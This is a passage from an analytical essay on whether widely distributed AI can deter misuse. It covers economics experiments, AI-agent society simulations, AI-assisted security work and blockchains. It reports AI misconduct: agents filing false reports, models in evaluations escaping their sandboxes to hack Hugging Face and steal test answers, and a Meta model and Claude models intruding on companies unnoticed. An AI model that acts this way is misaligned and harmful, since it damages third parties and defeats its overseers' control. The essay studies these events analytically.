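A single discussion helped players more than fines did. Players who could fine each other but not talk spent so much on punishment that they ended up worse off than groups without fines. The most successful groups made an agreement, chose to back it with fines and then rarely needed them. Groups that turned down the option of fines reached only 56%, but because groups chose for themselves, the successful ones may have been more cooperative to begin with. Even so, AI companies that want to check one another would probably do well to agree on what counts as an offence before penalising anyone.

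### Fines that hit the wrong people

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). When players could punish, the average contribution ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities, many players paid to punish people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. Some of this was probably revenge, since players who had lost tokens didn't know who had punished them but could guess that it was one of the generous players. Antisocial punishment was more common where people had less confidence in the law and were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

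The claim that widely distributed AI can keep misuse in check assumes that honest people will use their AI against the malicious few. The players in Athens and Boston had the same power to punish but used it very differently. So giving people the means to punish isn't enough, and how well it works may depend on how much they already trust one another and their courts.

In most of these games, a player who loses tokens to punishment can't retaliate directly. Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008) added a step in which that player could pay to punish the punisher. About a quarter of all punishments led to retaliation. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all. A small company that exposes a ransomware gang takes the same risk, because the gang can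 attack it in return.

Punishment can also enforce the wrong rule. The threat of punishment usually raises contributions in experiments, according to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, which tested a game in which contributing wasted the group's money. As the title indicates, players enforced the norm of contributing there too.

### Choosing a police force

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose at the start of each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could fine and reward one another and a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with fines in the first round. But contributions to the shared fund dwindled in the other group, and by the end nearly 93% of the players were in the group with fines, where most gave almost everything.

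Individual players still did the punishing in that experiment. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, also let players fund a kind of police force. In groups of five, each player could put €0.50 into a project or sit out the round for a guaranteed €0.40. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them out. To punish individually, players paid €0.50 per free rider to fine each one €1, after learning whether anyone had failed to contribute. To fund the police, they paid a €0.50 tax before anyone knew whether there would be an offender, and every free rider then lost €1 for each taxpayer.

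For the first ten rounds, players could fine only those who had given nothing to the project, and neither method was very popular. The experimenters then extended the fines to people who contributed to the project but didn't help pay for punishment. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group funded the police 87.5% of the time on average, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

The fines explain why nobody left. If the other four players pay the tax, a player who dodges it saves €0.50 and loses €4. But the police cost money even when there is nobody to punish. When everyone contributes and nobody is punished, each player earns €1.05 a round, and the tax takes nearly half of that. In groups that had only the police, the new rule cut average earnings by about a third, and Traulsen and colleagues calculated that these groups would have done better to go back to individual punishment.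 The researchers made the police expensive to see whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one, so real institutions may cost much less.

The players had built a shared enforcement body without a ruler to force it on them, but they kept it going only by penalising anyone who wouldn't pay for it. AI companies could do something similar by funding a joint team to investigate attacks and refusing to share warnings with companies that don't contribute. The experimenters collected the fines automatically, so nobody could bribe the laboratory police or turn them against a rival, but a joint team would lack that protection.

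### Theft and hidden offenders

In these games, players can destroy one another's money but can't keep it. In Powell and Wilson's *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), by contrast, people could produce goods or steal what others had produced, with no authority to stop them. In 2012, Wilson, Adam C. Smith and David Skarbek used a similar set-up to test Nozick's idea that people without a state would band together for protection. Each player had a stock to use for earning money, plundering others or guarding against plunder. In some sessions, players could form groups and pool their stocks. Groups didn't make players more cooperative and may have made the conflict worse, perhaps because they could pool their stocks for plunder as well as protection.

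Players in a public goods game can see who contributed what, which makes punishment far easier than it is on the internet. Suppose the other players in the four-player game could identify a free rider only one time in ten. He gains 12 tokens each time he keeps his money, so they would have to take 120 from him whenever they caught him, but he has only 44. Even if they took all 44 each time, they would need to catch him more than 27% of the time to make free riding unprofitable. If offenders are identified too rarely, a bigger fine can't deter them once the fine already takes everything they have.

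The stakes are also small. A player who misjudges an opponent loses a few euros, and no single move can ruin the whole group. These games are therefore better evidence about spam or minor fraud than about an engineered pathogen.

### The first societies of AI agents

Researchers can give AI agents more dangerous choices than an ethics board would allow with people, and can run the same simulated society many times. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, GovSim, which tests whether AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. Five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches in private, learned what everyone had taken and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit, so together the agents could safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake. In two other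 versions, they shared a pasture or a river.

Most of the fifteen models never sustained the resource for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. That fell to 5 of 15 when a greedy newcomer joined a settled group, though in at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The agents could only persuade one another, as they had no way to fine or expel anyone. They overused the resource less when they could talk.

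In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), nine AI agents running on GPT-3.5 each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, rob or give things away, though none ever gave anything away. An agent facing a robber could fight or submit. If it submitted, the robber became its superior and was supposed to protect it from then on.

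In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of actions before there was a ruler to less than 4% afterwards, while farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this with Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

The rules of the simulation strongly influenced the result. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its followers along, so groups could merge but never split. Once agents had begun to submit, the society could move only towards a single ruler. Unlike Icelandic farmers, who could at first change chieftains, these agents could not leave their superiors. So the simulation doesn't show that they needed a ruler to have peace, because the rules allowed no lasting alternative.

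### AI agents that punish and make laws

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated Gürerk's experiment with AI models. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with fines and rewards and one without. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, slightly more than Gürerk's human players. o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, gave 5.4 on average, and five or fewer 69% of the time. Its stated reasoning was that giving nothing maximised its own payoff.

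Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself make models more cooperative. But their results don't support a general rule that reasoning models free ride. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini rarely did so and kept contributing around half its tokens. Two of the other reasoning models played only one run each because of the cost.

Even the cooperative models relied more on rewards than people did. Gürerk's players gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards work among agents that are cooperative anyway, but a group that gives only rewards may have little protection against free riders, who lose much less by missing a one-token reward than by paying a three-token fine.

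Newer studies suggest that models aren't very good at peer punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents that contributed more received more punishment, as some people did in Athens. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because how much an agent was punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents discuss and write their own rules in 30 trials. They never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another. They left any penalties to the simulation or its overseer, but without a central authority they would have had to punish one another themselves.

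In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents stronger powers in a version of GovSim. They could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. Laws could limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. When the lake could feed all five agents, 75% of the communities with laws finished twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without laws. The difference could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

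He also ran a version in which the lake could eventually feed only four. Only 1 of 40 communities that voted on laws avoided starvation, and none of those without laws did. Making one agent a dictator raised this to 6 of 40, while giving the community some savings at the start raised it to 11. A central authority therefore helped less than savings did, though the dictator's result could be due to chance.

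The agents often proposed expelling someone and then voted against it. In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on different versions of an expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the agents could see who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot didn't show whom it would affect. A group of laboratories that hopes to cut off a reckless member might do better to agree on the conditions before anyone knows who that member will be.

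### False reports and blocked crimes

People who can't punish an offender can still report him. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in three simulations, in which they advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half of the agents were bad. In the main test, the researchers had trained the bad agents on harmful medical advice and insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with reporting. At first, a single report removed an agent from the game.

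The bad agents soon began reporting their honest competitors. In the social media and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents mostly told the truth, apparently because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports there too.

Ye and Steinhardt then designed systems that scored each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best of these removed half as many good agents while removing the same number of bad ones. Half the agents in these populations were bad, so a population with an honest majority would be easier to police. But somebody still has to keep the scores and decide which reports are true. The platform did both in the experiment, so the policing was only partly distributed.

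In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared punishing crimes with making them impossible. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which AI agents work, talk and vote, and can also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings. In the original simulation, all ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days, while another model's agents maintained a stable government. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only Grok agents, as a worst case.

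In one set of runs, the software checked each action and refused any crime before it took effect. It refused all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. This was pure denial, and it worked regardless of what the agents wanted. However, each crime was a separate command, so the designers knew every possible crime in advance. A real attacker can invent a method nobody has listed. The software also couldn't judge whether an allowed message was a lie.

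In other runs, agents could commit crimes and be sanctioned for them. A signed record of every action made attribution much easier. When victims could report from anywhere, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone, and crime was lower in four out of five matched pairs of runs. But the main offender, whose instructions encouraged its behaviour, kept offending. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study, and a sanctioned agent typically committed another crime within about an hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against those who had reported them, much as Nikiforakis's players did.

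A final study tested what happens when the central authority is dishonest. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the system that checked everyone's actions. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. The other agents could have proposed expelling members of the cheating organisation, but they never did. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating failed in all ten runs.

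This study is the most direct laboratory support for replacing a central controller with a system that nobody controls. Two of the three researchers designed the underlying software and all three worked on its rules, which is a conflict of interest, but they registered their plans beforehand and published the data. The agents could not attack the software itself, though a capable real intruder would probably try that first.

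### Mediators and nuclear threats

A central body can also help without having power over anyone. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about situations such as arms races, elections and medical care. In each scenario, two copies of a model chose independently between two actions. The pairs reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, where each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

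A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than messages, contracts, payments or penalties did. Messages and contracts sometimes made things worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The AI models playing it crashed in 6% of cases without any help, but in 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, often because each had learned that the other would swerve and drove straight on. If AI companies or states can find an adviser they all trust, they could therefore gain a lot from using one.

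In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested threats between AI models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level actions. The opponent backed down after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical use.

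The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their threats mostly led to more threats, and they seem reckless compared with the leaders of real nuclear states. If governments or companies let similar systems handle a crisis, deterrence could fail where cautious people would have found a way out.

But the 25% figure leaves out deterrence's greatest successes, when nobody makes a nuclear move, because Payne's count starts only after somebody has made one. We would also need to know how often opponents backed down after conventional attacks to tell whether nuclear threats helped. The games also had winners and losers, and some instructions warned a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A player with no population to protect has less reason to accept a draw than a real president does.

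The same model could behave very differently when the rules changed. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. The simulation also occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, the kind of failure that worried Sagan.

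Behaviour also changes from one model to the next, so results about AI agents go out of date quickly. Cobben and colleagues wanted to repeat their tests to see how stable the answers were, but the developers had already withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. A software rule that blocks a particular action works whichever model tries it, unless a new model is good enough at hacking to get around the rule.

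## Software security: what has happened as attackers and defenders both gained AI

Hacking is the only serious kind of misuse where both attackers and defenders have used strong AI outside the laboratory, so it is the best real test so far of whether widely distributed AI can keep misuse in check. But it is not a controlled test, and the public evidence is incomplete because companies choose which successes to publish and criminals publish very little.

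### From flaw to patch

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner didn't mean to allow, such as read other people's records. It can remain in a widely used program for years. An honest researcher who finds one checks that it is real and privately tells the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They write and release a patch, which everyone who runs the program then has to install. Many known flaws also get a number, called a CVE, in a public catalogue.

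By long-standing custom, someone who finds a software flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, they wait about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. An attacker may find the flaw before the maintainers do, or may wait for the patch, which reveals that there was a flaw, and attack machines whose owners haven't installed it.

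AI speeds up some of these steps more than others. In a contest for automated security tools held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Fixing lagged behind finding even though the contest didn't require persuading a maintainer to accept a patch or restarting a hospital's computers to install it. The report adds that defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure, and that AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws into widely used programs.

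### Ten thousand flaws in a few weeks

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 flaws in a single release.

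In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic didn't offer the model to the public. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

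Most of these figures come from a company that sells AI and has a reason to publicise them. The Firefox numbers are more convincing, because another organisation examined the flaws and thought them worth fixing. But Mozilla has paid engineers and can update most people's browsers automatically, while many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such projects. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

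| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some reports were recent, and some were probably wrong, since 3,225 were sent without outside review. But by May several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. The outside firms were also a bottleneck and had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates.

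Companies that fix their own code can work much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of a hosted tool called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. That is over three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from the stronger model. So the main shortage was of people to check and repair code. This is good evidence for wide access, at least among organisations with their own programmers.

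### A disputed count

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, calls the open-source results a "staggering failure". Garrity could credit 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Of those fixes, 15 had appeared since early September, while the number of candidate flaws had grown by almost 12,000.

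Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these claims with Anthropic's own figures and found some of the criticism fair and some based on a misreading. The ledger covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic's count of 629 patches is also nearly three times Garrity's 217, perhaps because the ledger reveals so little about a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Even so, 629 is only about an eighth of 5,087.

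Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he thinks undermines the talk of danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers could use them, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. This is consistent with the 94% that outside firms confirmed, because Anthropic now also runs a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. But the rejections do show that wide access can burden volunteers. When searching for flaws takes little effort, anyone can send them a pile of reports, and they have to work out which ones matter.

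The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, many honest people are searching the same code, and being in the majority gives them some protection. But criminals could be finding the same flaws too. In June, VulnCheck had asked how many flaws criminals would find and use before Anthropic reported them.

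### Proofs instead of patches

A test tries a program on some inputs, and an attacker looks for an input that the testers missed. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which can cover every input. Somebody states exactly what the program must never do, such as write to memory that it shouldn't touch, and then proves that it can't. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the human or AI that wrote it.

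Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much faster approach, developed with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. It also found bugs that people had missed for years and patched some of them before completing the proofs.

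This may be the best news for defenders in 2026. Even an attacker with a far better AI can't exploit memory errors in a program that can't make them. Everyone who uses the library benefits, including people with no AI of their own, and they can check the proof without a frontier model. It is also the closest thing yet to the verifiably secure code that Zuckerberg predicts.

The proofs are narrow. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state, so a library with no memory errors could still accept a wrong password. Proofs about code also can't stop an employee from giving a password to someone who calls and asks for it.

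*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers: the right tools may not exist, using them may be expensive, and people may not adopt the verified code. AI can lower the cost, but it does much less to get people to install the verified code.

### What attackers have done

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Anthropic published two of the best-documented cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and then threatened to publish it unless they were paid. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same agent to attack about thirty targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic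 estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out to be invalid.

The details of both cases are known because the attackers used a hosted model, so Anthropic could read the records, ban the accounts and warn the victims. Developers have no such records for downloaded models, so the published cases probably understate how much attackers use those models.

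Money lost is a poor measure of how much AI has helped attackers. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, a third more than the year before, but most of that was fraud rather than break-ins. The total for 2026 isn't due until 2027, and it won't show which crimes would have failed without AI. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited.

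### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most of the debate is about companies like Google, which are very different from most organisations. What they call trailing-edge organisations run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

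Many of these organisations have got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose a break-in takes $2,000 worth of skilled work and one clinic in twenty pays a $10,000 ransom. Each attempt brings in $500 on average, so the criminal leaves clinics alone. If AI cuts his cost to $50, he makes an average profit of $450 per attempt and can try every clinic in the country. AISI's long simulated attacks cost less than $100 each, so $50 isn't far-fetched.

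AI also gives organisations less time to install a patch before somebody exploits the flaw. If organisations that are still unpatched install it at a constant rate, with an average delay of *D* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*D*).

| Average time to install a patch | Still exposed if attacks begin after 30 days | Still exposed if attacks begin after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
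| 2 days | Almost none | 22% |
| 30 days | 37% | 90% |
| 180 days | 85% | 98% |

Faster attacks hurt organisations of middling speed most, raising the share still exposed from 37% to 90%. Nearly all of the slowest were already exposed, but they had been relying on criminals not bothering to attack them, and cheap attacks remove that protection.

Firms that use Google's servers or Apple's devices benefit from what those companies spend on security, but many firms also run in-house software that no supplier maintains. Murphy and Stone point out that companies tend to spend more only after a successful attack, and that a company rarely pays for all the harm to customers whose data it loses. Hopeful models of flaw-finding, such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's, assume that defenders put in the effort, which is doubtful for these firms.

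### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was alerted by its AI monitoring tools and discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

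Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* that the story drew a lot of attention.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack. The company also closed the flaws that had let the agent in, but it doesn't credit any AI with writing the patches. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta is therefore not quite accurate in citing the incident as an example of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". The incident is still a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, though Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, added that it was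 not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when OpenAI contacted it. So a defender using an open-weight model coped with an attack by frontier models, perhaps because working out what an intruder did is easier than breaking in.

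Attribution was less successful. Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but could not identify the model it had used, and the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI admitted it. A criminal gang would not have done so. The case therefore supports denial and quick response, but gives little reason to think that wide access to AI makes deterrence work.

### Meta's model and the victims who noticed nothing

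During a security test, one of Meta's models hacked another company by exploiting a flaw, after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally gave the model access to the internet. Meta confirmed the hack to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. On 11 August, the day after Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Fortune ran a story by Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, whose headline continues "days after his model hacked another company".

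Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, from unnamed sources, that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta attributed the incident to an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In a statement reported by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that the incident was a sophisticated attack or a "sandbox escape", meaning a break-out from a closed test environment.

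The headline is accurate, and the incident shows that a model of this strength can break into a real company, which a criminal could make it do on purpose. But no criminal had got hold of Meta's model, so the incident was not misuse and does not show that Zuckerberg's plan fails against misuse. Critics drew a different lesson, about AI escaping everyone's control. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

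After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations using only basic techniques. The earliest intrusions dated from April. When Anthropic notified the victims at the end of July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

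Anthropic had also overlooked an intrusion for about seven months, even though it had developed the attacking model and had the records on its own computers. In August it discovered transcripts that its first search had left out, and in them it found a fourth intrusion, from January.

### Who did the checking

The defence in these cases came from different places, and some of it was much more centralised than the rest.

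| Kind of defence | Who decided who could take part | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Organisations outside the programme had to wait |
| Account bans | The company hosting the model | They don't affect people running downloaded models |
| Open models, as at Hugging Face | Nobody | Defenders need the staff and computers to run them |

Glasswing gave its partners only a short head start. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, nine weeks after the programme began, less than the 90 days customarily allowed for fixing a single flaw. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access. More defenders may now get strong models, but Anthropic still decides who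 qualifies. OpenAI runs a similar programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in.

Many people shared the work of defence, and nobody directed them all. More than 99% of the year's CVEs were for flaws that Garrity could not credit to Anthropic, though people found many of those flaws without AI, and the count gives trivial and serious flaws equal weight. Anthropic sent reports to 680 separate projects, whose maintainers had to write the patches. Millions of owners then had to install them.

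A few companies decided who got the strongest models first, paid for much of the outside review and cut off the attackers they caught. Police, courts and intelligence agencies were also still at work. The record is therefore stronger evidence that misuse can be kept in check with several gatekeepers and a state than with no gatekeepers. No one has yet seen what happens when everyone gets the best hacking model on the same day without safeguards.

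### What experts expected

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites a 2025 poll by Potter and colleagues as a sign of growing agreement that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. A single poll can't show that agreement is growing, and this one came before Mythos Preview and the 123 proofs. But AI has since found flaws much faster than people patch them, which fits a short-term advantage for attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had similarly forecast that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027 while also helping defenders.

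Experts may also mean different things when they say that attack has the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the phrase can refer to how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do or how tempting it is to attack. The estimates he had earlier collected of an attack's cost differed by a factor of a million.

Lohn examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. One argument for defenders, made by Howard, is that they outnumber attackers, and another is that they can watch their own networks. But attackers choose when and whom to strike, and defenders often need approval before making a change. A poll that asks for one overall answer hides these differences. Whether widely distributed AI can keep misuse in check depends on them,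 because having more defenders helps with searching for flaws but does little to speed up approvals.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Counts of break-ins can misrepresent the balance between attackers and defenders because they include only the break-ins that victims notice and report. Suppose intruders break into 300 organisations one year and a third of the victims notice and report it, giving 100 recorded cases. The next year intruders break into 600, but they are stealthier and only a sixth of the victims notice and report it. The count is still 100, although the number of break-ins has doubled. Recorded attacks can also rise while real ones fall if defenders buy better monitoring tools.

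Anthropic's review started from the attacker's records, so Anthropic could count how many victims had noticed, which is impossible from a list of reported crimes. Two or three organisations are far too few to estimate a rate, and accidental intrusions during tests may differ from a gang's attacks. But if two of these organisations missed an attack that used only basic techniques, the true number of break-ins could be several times the recorded number.

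Rapid change makes the figures harder to interpret. Murphy and Stone's survey figures are from 2025, when no company had released a model like Mythos Preview. By the time the 2026 crime totals come out, attackers and defenders will be using newer models. A rise in losses could then come from better attacks, more attackers, or delays in patching flaws that AI found the year before, and each would call for a different response.

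Some findings hold despite these doubts. Hugging Face caught an intrusion by frontier models, and the 123 proofs are correct whatever attackers do next. Even if Anthropic's count were wrong by a factor of three, maintainers would still be far behind in patching the flaws that have been found. But a year with few known attacks is weak evidence that defenders are winning, even against very large attacks, because intruders can stay hidden. In 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had kept hidden access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

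## Public blockchains: a working system designed to have no one in charge

A public blockchain is a ledger of who owns which coins, and many computers around the world keep copies of it. Its designers wanted it to work without a bank, a court or anyone else in charge. Anyone can watch stolen coins move, whereas a hospital may never learn that an intruder copied its records. But people can join without giving their names, which also helps thieves, and normally nobody can reverse a theft. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, has run since 2009 with a great deal of money at stake, so it is probably the closest thing to a full-scale trial of keeping misuse in check without a central authority.

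The results differ a lot between the ledger itself and the programs and companies that people have built on top of it.

### How a majority protects the ledger

Bitcoin's ledger grows by one block of payments about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by making huge numbers of guesses, and the winner earns new coins. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. If two versions of the ledger exist, everyone accepts the one that took more work to produce.

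A thief can try to exploit this rule by paying an exchange in bitcoin, withdrawing dollars and then publishing a rival version of the ledger in which he never made the payment. To succeed, his version has to overtake the honest one, and Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated the odds of this in 2008. A thief who has a share *q* of all computing power and starts *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability [*q*/(1 − *q*)]ᶻ if *q* is below one half, and with certainty otherwise.

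| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% or more | Certain |

An attacker with 10% has almost no chance of winning, but the last few percentage points before 50% raise his chances a great deal, so in Hirshleifer's terms the contest is very decisive near the middle. An attacker who wins can reverse his own payments and keep other people's out of the ledger, which is known as a majority attack. He can't spend their coins without their secret keys.

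Bitcoin is working software that relies on an honest majority, as Altman's and Howard's arguments do, but the majority is of computing power rather than people. A warehouse full of machines therefore counts for more than thousands of hobbyists. In June 2014 one mining pool, GHash.io, briefly reached about half of Bitcoin's computing power. Some miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%.

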